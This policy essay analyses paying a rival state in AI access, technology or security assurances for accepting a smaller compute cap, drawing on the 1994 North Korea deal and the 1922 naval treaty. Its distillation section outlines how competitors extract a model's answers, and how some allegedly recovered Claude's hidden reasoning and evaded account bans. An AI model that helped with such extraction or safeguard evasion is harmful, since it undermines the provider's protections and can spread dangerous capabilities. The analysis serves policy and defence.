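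The benefits may not remain purely economic, though. A strong model can write code and plan experiments for Chinese AI laboratories, and they can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. If help with research alone made the smaller state's 5 million H100-equivalents as productive as 5.6 million, the erosion ratio of model access would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Barring AI developers from the service would reduce this effect, provided the company could identify them.

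The value of access also depends on the alternatives. Russian companies, which Anthropic also excludes, are turning to Chinese models. Sostav's *90% россиян могли потерять доступ к Claude* cites one firm's figures in which the Chinese share of requests rose from 15.4 percent in May 2026 to 38 percent in November. Anthropic tightened its rules only in mid-November, so most of the shift probably happened before then. One company founder attributes the shift to fear of losing access for political reasons. Chinese companies can use the same Chinese models at home, so they would gain only the difference in quality between these and the best American models. They might also hesitate to build anything important on a service that Washington could stop.

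### Prepaid capacity, several suppliers and deposited weights

Washington could deposit a year's payment for the capacity with a neutral bank, which would release the money to China if the service stopped without good cause. At the earlier rent of $2 an hour, 600,000 H100-equivalents cost about $10.5 billion a year. Washington would lose that sum by breaking its promise, but a government that thinks its security is at stake could tolerate the loss. The payment also wouldn't quickly restore a Chinese hospital's system that depended on the service.

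Spreading the service over several companies protects against a technical failure or a change of policy at one of them. If each of three suppliers had an independent 20 percent chance of stopping service in a given year, the chance that all three stopped would be 0.8 percent. American suppliers aren't independent, because the US government can order all of them to stop. A supplier outside the United States would help more if it had a comparable model and didn't rely on American chips, but few such suppliers exist outside China.

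The strongest protection would be to deposit encrypted weights in a third country, which would run the model for China if Washington cut off the service in breach of the treaty. The host would need enough chips in reserve and would have to be willing to resist American pressure. It would also become an obvious target for thieves. The parties could disagree about what counts as a breach, and the hardest dispute would arise if Washington said it had stopped the service because the model was dangerous. Releasing the same model from the deposit would then defeat the purpose of stopping it. Depositing an older model with a long safety record would avoid most of that danger, but China's own developers might already have matched it, in which case it would not make up for losing access to the best American AI.

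## Distillation: what model access can give away

The earlier estimate that model access would restore 600,000 H100-equivalents covers only the work the models do for Chinese users. It leaves out distillation, in which Chinese developers would train their own models on those models' answers. Researchers call the model that provides the answers the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student". If China used guaranteed access in this way, then even after the access ended, it would keep much of what it had gained.

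### How distillation works

A developer that wants its model to write better software might take four steps:

1. It chooses prompts, for example 100,000 programming problems that its own model often gets wrong.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. If it can, it also saves the reasoning, meaning the working that the teacher writes out before its final answer.
3. It filters the results by running each program, discarding those that fail and removing duplicates.
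4. It trains the student on what remains, adjusting the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's text, token by token.

The text contains less information than the teacher has. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a probability. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 8 percent. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can train the student to match all these probabilities, while an outside customer usually sees only the word "Canberra". But the missing probabilities may not matter much for large students. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching the probabilities raised the score of a student with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) by 4.3 points on a mathematics test and did nothing for one with 4 billion. So hiding the probabilities probably gives little protection against a serious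 competitor, although the largest student tested had only 8 billion parameters.

The teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The student writes the answers and the teacher only returns scores, so hiding the teacher's reasoning offers little protection. But the student's developer needs its own chips to generate the attempts.

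A student model can learn more from having its own attempts scored than from imitating a stronger model. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let a student consult a stronger model during long tasks, then tested the student alone. The full method, which scored the student's own attempts, reached 59.8. Imitating the responses from the consultations reached 55.4, and learning from the student's own successes without the stronger model reached 52.1.

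Some transfer needs no training, so treaty inspectors who looked only for training runs would miss it. *D-Skill* (2026) compares the teacher's and the student's attempts at the same tasks and turns the differences into written instructions for the student, without changing any weights. In a similar project, *Evidence Over Plans* (2026), the teacher's work on 86 tasks cost between $852 and $2,126.

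### The accusations against Chinese developers

Distillation is normal practice when a company owns the teacher model. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models trained on R1's answers. It reported that this training worked better for a small model than reinforcement learning alone.

The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic didn't say how many accounts each company used. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made larger claims about more companies. All the figures below are minimums.

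| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |

These totals don't measure training data. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also says Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as its Kimi model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts from resellers, and a count of its own traffic wouldn't include them.

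OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February. It said that Chinese developers had moved from collecting reasoning to "multi-stage pipelines" that also generate and clean data and train models on preferences (quoted in Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). In April, a White House memorandum alleged industrial-scale campaigns, mainly by organisations in China, but didn't name the organisations, according to Defense One (2026).

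In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that the companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

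At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1, though DeepSeek might have used it for a later version.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry also objected to "overly broad geographic restrictions" in American developers' terms of use. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies on these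 grounds. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them.

The charge of double standards has some basis. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Kimi is openly available, while Anthropic prohibits use of its models from China.

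The evidence that Chinese companies collected answers on a large scale seems fairly strong, because Anthropic can see its own traffic and its reports describe the methods in detail. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs. There is much less evidence about how much the answers helped the companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures quantifies how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector.

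### How much capability transfers

Controlled experiments give mixed results. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a student model with 7 billion parameters scored 68.4 percent on a mathematics test before distillation and 67.8 percent afterwards. Its teacher was a related model twice its size, and the student was already good at the test, so it may have had little left to learn.

The student's size can limit how much it learns from the teacher. In an experiment in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that called a model between 3 and 85 times on each problem, and the student was trained to match it in a single attempt. The teacher almost always improved with more calls, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no such clear trend and stopped improving after two passes through the data. A student with 4 billion parameters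 overtook the teacher.

The amount of distinct data matters too. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found that repeating the same examples about twelve times made student models worse at answering questions. They improved when the same amount of training was spread over nine times as much distinct data. A developer therefore can't distill much capability by reusing a small set of answers.

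Distillation also doesn't remove the advantage of having more compute. *Rec-Distill* (2026) studied recommendation systems, which choose what to show users, and found that distillation improved students of all sizes without much changing how quickly performance rose with size. If this holds for language models, a state with more chips will get a better model from the same answers.

Anthropic's claims are stronger. It says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and software tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also says that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. Its September report gives no figures for these effects. If the claims are right, a guaranteed service that blocked questions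 about weapons could still make the student more dangerous.

### What 16 million exchanges would cost

If a developer collects 16 million exchanges, the February total, and the answers average 2,000 tokens, it has 32 billion tokens. The 2,000-token average is a guess, but the security agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" also suggests an average in the thousands. The prices and the student model's size below are assumptions.

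| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the answers from the teacher's provider | 32 billion tokens at $20 per million | $640,000 |
| Pay experts to write them | 16 million answers, half an hour each at $50 an hour | $400 million |
| Generate them with the developer's own model, keeping one in ten | 320 billion tokens, or about 89,000 H100-hours at $2 | $180,000 |
| Train a student with 30 billion parameters on them once | 5.8 × 10^21 operations, or 3,200 H100-hours at $2 | $6,400 |

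Getting training data from a teacher model costs over 99 percent less than paying experts to produce it. But a developer can produce the data for even less with its own model if that model solves one problem in ten and the developer can check the answers automatically. Access to the teacher is most valuable for problems that the developer's model almost never solves or whose answers are hard to check.

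MIRI's draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations. The run in the last row falls below that level if inspectors count it separately from the student's earlier training. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could finish it in a little over eight days.

The student model still needs its original training. If that training used 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, it took about 470 times as much computation as the distillation. Distillation replaces some of the later work, such as collecting examples and running reinforcement learning.

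None of these figures shows how much compute distillation is worth. The $400 million could rent about 23,000 H100s for a year, but the developer mostly saved experts' time, and chips wouldn't necessarily have produced the same answers. Counting all the compute that went into the teacher would be just as misleading, because it would assume that the student gained all of the teacher's capabilities.

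A proper estimate would require training two student models, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and measuring how much more compute the second needed to reach the same score. The result would probably vary by task. If the second student needed three times as much compute for programming but only 1.2 times as much for scientific research, no single conversion into H100-equivalents would be right for both. The treaty's parties would have to choose the tasks that worried them most and accept a wide margin of error.

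### Protections against distillation

Identity checks help a provider exclude unwanted users, but distillers adapt. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic moved to another pool. Under a guarantee, Chinese users could register openly and would have less need for fraud. But a registered hospital could pass its transcripts to an AI developer, and the provider would see only normal medical questions.

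Rate limits would do little to prevent distillation at the scale of the proposed guarantee. At the earlier rate of 1,000 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, 600,000 units would produce 32 billion tokens in less than a minute. If 10,000 institutions each saved just five exchanges a day, together they would have 16 million within a year. A limit low enough to prevent this would make the service nearly worthless.

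Hiding the teacher's reasoning looks more promising. When *DistillGuard* removed the reasoning from the training data, the student's mathematics score fell from 68.4 to 31.4 percent, which is worse than not distilling at all. A competent developer would notice the drop and stop using the data, but would still have lost a source of training material. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, but Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered the full reasoning by saving a coded reference to it and getting Claude to convert the reference back into text in a new session. Anthropic has since added further protections.

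Providers can also look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of similar prompts or accounts that run around the clock. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the American agencies suggest that providers limit the depth of reasoning for suspected distillers or move them to weaker models without telling them. This is reasonable when the provider owes the user nothing. Under a treaty, secretly giving a Chinese hospital worse answers would be dangerous, and Beijing could fairly call it a breach.

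Strong safeguards on particular subjects may work better. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber capabilities from Fable 5 and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose protections it considered weaker. A guarantee covering several providers would therefore need a common minimum standard, or distillers would go to the provider with the weakest safeguards.

The remaining option is to penalise distillation. Anthropic's terms already prohibit it, evidently without much effect in China. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill in Congress that would publish a list of the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them. A treaty could add fines or reduce the volume of access. But a student model keeps what it has learned, so a penalty has to be large enough to deter distillation before it happens.

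### Why a state-backed guarantee makes refusal harder

An American provider can currently ban an account on suspicion, and it doesn't have to serve China at all. Under a guarantee of access, it would need a reason to refuse. It might have to show a joint panel how it had identified a distiller, which would help others avoid detection. The two governments might also disagree about whether proven distillation broke the rules, because Beijing regards distillation as legitimate.

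Governments that depend on a service have good reason to restrict the supplier's right to stop it. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that a presidential memorandum requires companies to get the US government's approval before disabling or degrading AI systems that American troops depend on. China would probably want similar protection for its hospitals and power companies.

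A user with 1 percent of the guaranteed capacity could collect 32 billion tokens in an hour and a half, so a panel that took a month to decide would act far too late to protect the provider. A better rule would let the provider suspend a single user immediately and explain afterwards, while the total volume available to China stayed the same. The provider then couldn't save capacity by inventing suspicions, and China would lose little from a mistaken suspension. But if the Chinese government organised the collection through many users, suspending them one at a time wouldn't stop it.

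### When the student's own compute is the limit

A country with a few thousand chips can use distillation to improve a small model with little compute, but it can't train a very large one and would struggle to serve many users. Under the hypothetical quota, by contrast, China could use 500,000 of its 5 million H100-equivalents to complete a run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's upper limit, in about six and a half weeks. It could therefore build a student model large enough to learn a great deal from the best American models.

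The quota would still limit how many copies of that student China could run and how many experiments it could conduct to move beyond the teacher. Distillation therefore weakens the cap only modestly if Washington mainly wants to limit how much AI work China can do in total, but it could defeat much of the cap's purpose, even if China stayed within the quota, if Washington mainly wants to keep China from having a model as capable as the best American one.

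How much distillation gives away also depends on the age of the teacher model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Guaranteed access to each new release would let Chinese developers follow the frontier closely. If the guarantee covered only models at least a year old, distillation would mostly help them move towards the level American developers had reached a year earlier, but the access would also be worth less to other Chinese users.

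## Technology transfer and the 1994 US–North Korea Agreed Framework

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States offered North Korea two modern nuclear power reactors if it froze the older ones that could supply plutonium for bombs. The deal lasted eight years. It is probably the closest precedent for giving technology to a rival that accepts a smaller compute quota, because the reactors came from the same field of technology as the programme they were meant to stop.

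### What each side promised

North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, which could generate 5 megawatts of electricity. It was building two larger ones, of 50 and 200 megawatts. It also had a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

Under the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1994), North Korea had to freeze the nuclear facilities covered by the deal and remain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars it from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the United States had to arrange for North Korea to receive two light-water reactors, the type most countries use, and supply heavy fuel oil until the first was finished.

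| When | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring | |
| Within three months | Lowers barriers to trade and investment | Lower barriers to trade and investment; begin oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| When much of the reactor project is complete | Lets the IAEA check all its nuclear material, including past production | Deliver the key nuclear components only after this |
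| When both reactors are complete (target date 2003) | Finishes dismantling the old facilities | Have supplied about 2,000 megawatts in total |

The two governments also agreed to open offices in each other's capitals and, as they resolved other disputes, to exchange ambassadors.

The text describes the oil as an offset for the energy North Korea gave up. Burned in a power station, 500,000 tons would generate roughly 1.9 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as all three North Korean reactors would have produced running 85 percent of the time. But only the smallest was working, and it accounted for 5 of the 255 megawatts. The oil therefore compensated almost entirely for capacity that did not yet exist, as a compute fund would if it used planned stock as its baseline. The new reactors were a much larger offer, with almost eight times the capacity of the three they were to replace.

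Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, so the payment could have restored some of the capability that North Korea gave up. They are harder to misuse than the reactors they were meant to replace, because North Korea would have had to import enriched fuel for them and inspectors can easily tell when an operator shuts one down to remove the fuel. Robert Gallucci, who led the American negotiators, said at a Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing, *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), that he would have preferred coal-fired plants but that North Korea insisted on modern nuclear technology.

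### Late oil and unfinished reactors

President Clinton did not have the money for the deal. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), he promised to use "the full powers of my office" to facilitate the financing. But the deal was an executive agreement, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* stresses that his administration needed Congress to carry it out. Gallucci later recalled asking Congress, without success, to help pay for the reactors.

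In March 1995, the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to deliver the oil and build the reactors. By 1998, KEDO put the cost of the reactors at $4.6 billion. South Korea agreed to pay 70 percent and Japan $1 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International, leaving others to pay about 8 percent, or some $380 million. The European Union promised 75 million ECU, the euro's predecessor. Japan covered the gap for two years, after which KEDO sought contributions from other countries, including Canada and Qatar, Nuclear Engineering International later reported.

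The oil was cheaper than the reactors, but its funding and delivery ran into problems sooner. In 1995, Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress to expect an American contribution to KEDO of $20 million to $30 million a year, because he thought other countries would pay the rest. By 1998, a year's oil cost $55 million to $65 million, and KEDO had started the year $47 million in debt. It expected to have shipped 216,000 of the promised 500,000 tons by the end of July, more than nine months into the delivery year.

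Americans disagreed about who had caused the shortage. Senator Craig Thomas, who chaired the hearing, said that as far as he knew, Congress had provided everything the administration had requested to buy oil. But that October, Congress was resisting the next $35 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (1998). Both the administration and Congress seem to have contributed to the shortage, the administration by asking for too little and Congress because many members disliked a deal they had never approved.

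North Korea responded by starting maintenance work at its frozen reprocessing plant, and its foreign ministry warned of "unpredictably serious" consequences if Washington didn't meet its obligations. It also complained about the reactors, but KEDO's director insisted that they were ahead of schedule. This can only have meant KEDO's own revised schedule. KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project* shows that work at the site began under a preliminary contract in August 1997 and continued under it through most of 1999. By the time the main contract took over, five of the nine years to the target date had passed.

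Diplomatic relations improved little. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) lists lower trade barriers, liaison offices and an exchange of ambassadors among the promised steps that never happened. Gallucci described the early American measures as minimal but thought the pace appropriate, given North Korea's behaviour. North Korea had sent submarines into South Korean waters, and in August 1998 it tried to launch a satellite on a long-range rocket.

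### The enrichment dispute

Nuclear bombs commonly use either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which engineers make by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The freeze covered only the graphite reactors and related facilities. North Korea had also agreed to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, but the Agreed Framework gave inspectors no immediate way to check for enrichment.

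Leon Sigal, a specialist in American diplomacy with North Korea, cites Secretary of State Colin Powell as saying that North Korea started acquiring centrifuges from Pakistan in 1998. Sigal says this equipment was barely enough for a pilot programme and that, according to American intelligence, North Korea sought much more in 2001. He points out that the purchases began soon after North Korea had threatened to leave the deal because the United States was slow to carry out its side. The timing suggests that these delays may have prompted the purchases, but North Korea might have bought centrifuges anyway. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, defends the deal in 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015), but he thinks the centrifuges were clearly meant to provide a second route to nuclear weapons.

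The Clinton administration had known about North Korea's interest in centrifuges and had pressed Pakistan to stop helping. In 2002, new intelligence suggested a much larger programme, and in October an American envoy confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. KEDO's board decided in November to stop oil deliveries from December. According to KEDO, North Korea then expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. KEDO stopped building the reactors in December 2003 and abandoned them in May 2006. Five months later, North Korea tested its first nuclear device.

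### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The CIA estimated in 2002 that the small reactor could produce about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year and the two larger ones together about 275 kilograms. How much plutonium the deal prevented depends mainly on when North Korea would otherwise have finished the larger reactors. The estimates below cover 1995 to 2002 and assume 6 kilograms per bomb, because Gallucci equated the small reactor's annual output with one bomb.

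| Without the deal, the larger reactors start | Calculation | Plutonium avoided | Bombs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 years × 6 kg | 48 kg | 8 |
| At the start of 2002 | 48 kg + 1 year × 275 kg | 323 kg | 54 |
| At the start of 2000 | 48 kg + 3 years × 275 kg | 873 kg | 146 |

Official estimates also vary. Gallucci told the Senate in 1998 that, without the freeze, the facilities would already have produced enough plutonium for about ten weapons. History News Network cites a US intelligence estimate that by 2003 the programme could have been producing enough for 30 bombs a year. That estimate implies about 9 kilograms per bomb, which would lower the totals in the last column by a third.

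The higher estimates assume that North Korea, a very poor country, could have finished both reactors during the 1990s, when it was suffering a famine. It did not finish them after 2003 either, when the deal no longer prevented it, perhaps because eight years of neglect had ruined them or because it could never have completed them. The United States spent more than $400 million on energy aid under the deal. That is about $8 million per kilogram of plutonium avoided using the lowest estimate, and less than $500,000 using the highest, not counting South Korean and Japanese spending.

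The freeze only delayed North Korea's use of plutonium it had already made. The small reactor's 8,000 used fuel rods contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. American technicians had sealed the rods in canisters for eventual removal from the country, but they were still at Yongbyon in 2002. North Korea extracted the plutonium, and Hecker thinks it probably built a bomb within a year.

### Did North Korea cheat, or did both sides fall short?

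President Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honoured the agreement and North Korea hadn't (Nautilus Institute, *DPRK Briefing Book*). On this reading, the deal gave a hostile government fuel and time while it developed another way to make bomb material. North Korea's other activities support this interpretation. According to Hecker and Serbin, the country secretly continued to research weapon designs and maintain its test site during the freeze, exported uranium gas to Libya and helped Syria build a reactor for producing plutonium.

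The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Dilemma* adds that IAEA inspections should have begun by May 2002 and never did. It argues that the deal collapsed because North Korea realised the Bush administration would enforce the inspections. But the agreement tied full inspection to the completion of a significant part of the reactor project, without giving a date. Because the payer was late in delivering the reactors, North Korea could argue that the inspections weren't due yet, which weakened the payer's claim to them.

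Defenders of the deal stress that North Korea largely kept its promises about plutonium for eight years. Lewis asks why Washington would punish North Korea for cheating on uranium by lifting its limits on plutonium. He quotes John Bolton, a senior State Department official at the time, who later called the intelligence on uranium enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for" to destroy the agreement. North Korea had already tested a bomb when the Bush administration offered it energy aid in 2007 to shut down the same reactor.

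Hecker argues that North Korea pursued diplomacy and nuclear weapons at the same time so that it would have one if the other failed. In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin argue that each of North Korea's leaders was at times seriously interested in better relations with Washington. Hecker estimates that the country had no nuclear weapons in 2000 and enough material for about 45 in 2020. However, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, also titled *Hinge Points*, notes that his analysis rests on an untestable assumption that North Korea would cooperate if given the right incentives.

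Gallucci has consistently defended the deal without claiming that it changed North Korea. He told the Senate that it was worth the $50 million to $60 million a year it cost, a small sum compared with the cost of sending more forces to the region, and admitted that secret facilities might exist. Wit, Poneman and Gallucci argued in *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis* (2004) that a deal can be worthwhile even if the other side cheats, provided the payer benefits each day the other side complies and isn't much worse off when it cheats. In *Fallout* (2025), a review of a book by Joel Wit, Gallucci wrote that by the 1980s North Korea's founder already regarded nuclear weapons as essential to the country's survival.

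If Gallucci is right about that, perhaps no payment could have persuaded North Korea to give up nuclear weapons permanently, but a modest one could buy a temporary freeze. The freeze kept plutonium from North Korea for years at a fairly low price, and ending it made the problem worse, even though the critics seem right that North Korea never abandoned its ambitions.

### Freezing chips or destroying them

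A freeze leaves the recipient able to restart its program. This is dangerous for the provider of compensation, but it also protects the recipient if the compensation stops. North Korea used this protection in 1998, when it worked on the reprocessing plant because the oil was late. Its bargaining position would have been much weaker if it had dismantled everything first. The agreement did not require North Korea to finish dismantling its old facilities until the new reactors were complete, so every delay in building the reactors also kept those facilities in place.

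Suppose a state agrees to give up 3 million H100-equivalents that it already owns. If it puts them all in sealed storage, it could break the seals and have them running again within weeks. If it destroys them all immediately, it loses its leverage before receiving most of the payment. Instead, it could seal all 3 million and destroy 500,000 each time it received a sixth of the payment. If the payer stopped halfway, the state would have received half the money and could restart half the chips.

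A long freeze benefits the payer more with chips than with plutonium, because stored chips lose value as better ones appear, while plutonium in a sealed canister remains usable for thousands of years. If chips lost 30 percent of their value each year, they would retain about 6 percent after eight years. Freezing them that long would be almost as effective as dismantling them, as long as the state couldn't replace them with new ones. If the treaty also halted improvements in chips, the stored ones would keep much more of their value.

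### Why large goods are poor payment

The new reactors could generate electricity only once they were complete. After nearly twelve years, North Korea had received no electricity from them, although KEDO and its members had spent heavily. South Korea is still discussing with KEDO how to handle its loans for the project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

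Oil worked better as compensation, despite irregular deliveries, because each shipment was useful on its own and a shortfall was visible within months. A compute agreement could similarly provide monthly access to a service, or equip one hospital at a time, rather than promise a research complex in ten years.

Large goods can be slow to deliver, which limits the damage to the provider if a deal breaks down. KEDO hadn't delivered the reactors' key nuclear components when the Agreed Framework collapsed, so North Korea never acquired working reactors that it could have misused, although the delay also made the reactors poor compensation.

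### Uncovered routes

A cap on chips makes some other ways of gaining AI capability more attractive. A state limited to 5 million H100-equivalents can't buy more chips, but a training method that is 10 percent more efficient gives it the equivalent of another 500,000, so it has more reason to pay for research on such methods. It could also put more effort into distillation, or rent chips abroad if the treaty didn't count them.

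MIRI's draft would restrict research on more efficient algorithms, but inspectors would find it hard to verify compliance. A few researchers with a modest number of chips are easier to hide than centrifuges, which are themselves easier to hide than reactors. Wit and his co-authors faced a similar problem and concluded that nobody could confidently verify a ban on all of North Korea's nuclear activities. Under their test, the payer would ask how much the cap would still be worth if the state secretly made its algorithms twice as efficient. If the answer is very little, the payer shouldn't buy the cap at that price.

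### Ranking AI technology transfers

The technology offered to a state for accepting a smaller compute quota could range from medical software to the methods that companies use to train their best models. The table lists the options by how much they would erode the cap, from least to most. The ratings are rough judgements that assume inspectors can enforce the quota.

| Transfer | Cap erosion while the agreement lasts | Erosion if it collapses | Can the provider take it back? |
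|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow medical or scientific models | Close to zero | Close to zero | Yes, if it hosts them; no, if it transfers the weights |
| Energy equipment | Close to zero if chips are the main limit | Low to moderate | Partly, by withholding parts and servicing |
| Safety and security methods | Usually low | Usually low | No |
| Chipmaking knowledge | Close to zero | High | No |
| Training algorithms | High | High | No |

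A model that only reads medical scans does little to help its user build other AI systems. Scientific models need more care, because one that designs proteins might help its user develop biological weapons. The erosion ratio would be about zero despite this serious danger, because it measures only regained compute.

Energy equipment includes turbines, transformers and cooling systems. A state that has reached its quota can't use extra electricity to run more AI chips, but if the agreement broke down, it would have the electricity to expand quickly. A provider can't realistically recover a turbine but may be able to stop maintaining it. Small units are better than a large power station for the same reason that oil was better than reactors.

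Safety methods include tests for dangerous behaviour and ways to keep a model from following harmful instructions. Security methods protect a model's weights from thieves. Some safety research also makes models more useful. For example, training on people's ratings of answers helped turn early language models into practical assistants. The provider can't take these methods back once it shares them, but it often wouldn't want to, because it benefits when its rival's AI is safer. For the same reason, the methods may be weak inducements, since China has no reason to accept a smaller quota in exchange for them if it expects Washington to share them anyway.

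Chipmaking knowledge, like chipmaking equipment, mainly matters if the state leaves the agreement. Suppose a state can make 1 million H100-equivalents a year when 40 percent of the chips it produces work. If foreign engineers teach it to raise that share to 60 percent, it can make 1.5 million with the same machines. The additional equipment in the earlier example would achieve the same output, but unlike knowledge, it would eventually need replacement parts.

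Training algorithms are the worst technology to transfer because they increase capability immediately, leave the number of chips unchanged and are easy to copy. If an algorithm halved the compute needed for all of a state's AI work, its 5 million H100-equivalents would do the work of 10 million. The state would gain the equivalent of 5 million after giving up 3 million, an erosion ratio of about 1.7. Plan A, which would have companies publish their training methods, relies on a ceiling on AI capability to contain this effect. A treaty that limited only chips would have no such ceiling.

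The safer transfers would probably not compensate China for much of its loss. North Korea wanted reactors it couldn't build, while China already makes large amounts of energy equipment and its companies can develop their own medical models. China would most value the technology in the last two rows of the table.

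## Security assurances

A state that accepts less compute than its rival may worry about its safety more than its economy. Medical models and turbines do nothing about that worry, whereas a security assurance addresses it directly and need not give the recipient any compute. Governments can offer each other several kinds of protection:

- A promise not to attack costs nothing to make. The government that made it can break it overnight.
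- A promise to defend depends on whether the defender is willing to fight when the time comes. It might persuade a small country with a dangerous neighbour. It would do little for China, which mainly fears the United States.
- A physical limit on forces removes something an attacker would need, such as a naval base within reach of the other state's coast.

A physical limit doesn't depend on trust alone, because a government that breaks it must first build what it lacks, which takes time and is hard to hide. Suppose a base takes four years to build. If the other state notices after six months and needs three years to build more warships, it will be ready six months before the base is. The limit protects that state as long as it can notice and respond before the construction is finished.

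### How Japan came to accept 60 percent

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best precedent for compensating a state that accepts a smaller share. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships. In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop, scrap many of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and keep their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6.

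Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives the eventual limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Seventy percent would have been 367,500 tons, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size allowed. Naval officers on both sides still thought this difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet.

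Hughes defended his figure in a telegram that the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He had counted existing ships plus the work already done on unfinished ones, which gave a ratio nearer 10:5, and he called his offer of 10:6 "very liberal". Japan's quota was thus above the baseline he used. An equivalent baseline for compute would fall between present and planned stock.

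Admiral Kato, head of the Japanese delegation, said he needed a way to justify the lower figure at home, where 60 percent would "rankle" with the public. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* quotes the minutes of his talks, which American officials reread in 1936. Kato said it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and he offered similar restraint on some Japanese islands. Hughes first suggested letting either country fortify its islands after giving notice, in which case the other could leave the naval agreement and build ships. He later accepted a freeze, provided that Japan also accepted the ratio and a treaty in which the Pacific powers respected each other's islands.

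The freeze became Article XIX, which barred new bases and fortifications, larger repair facilities and stronger coastal defences on the American islands in the western Pacific, in Hong Kong and on several Japanese island groups. Hawaii was exempt, as was Singapore, which lies west of the boundary of the British zone.

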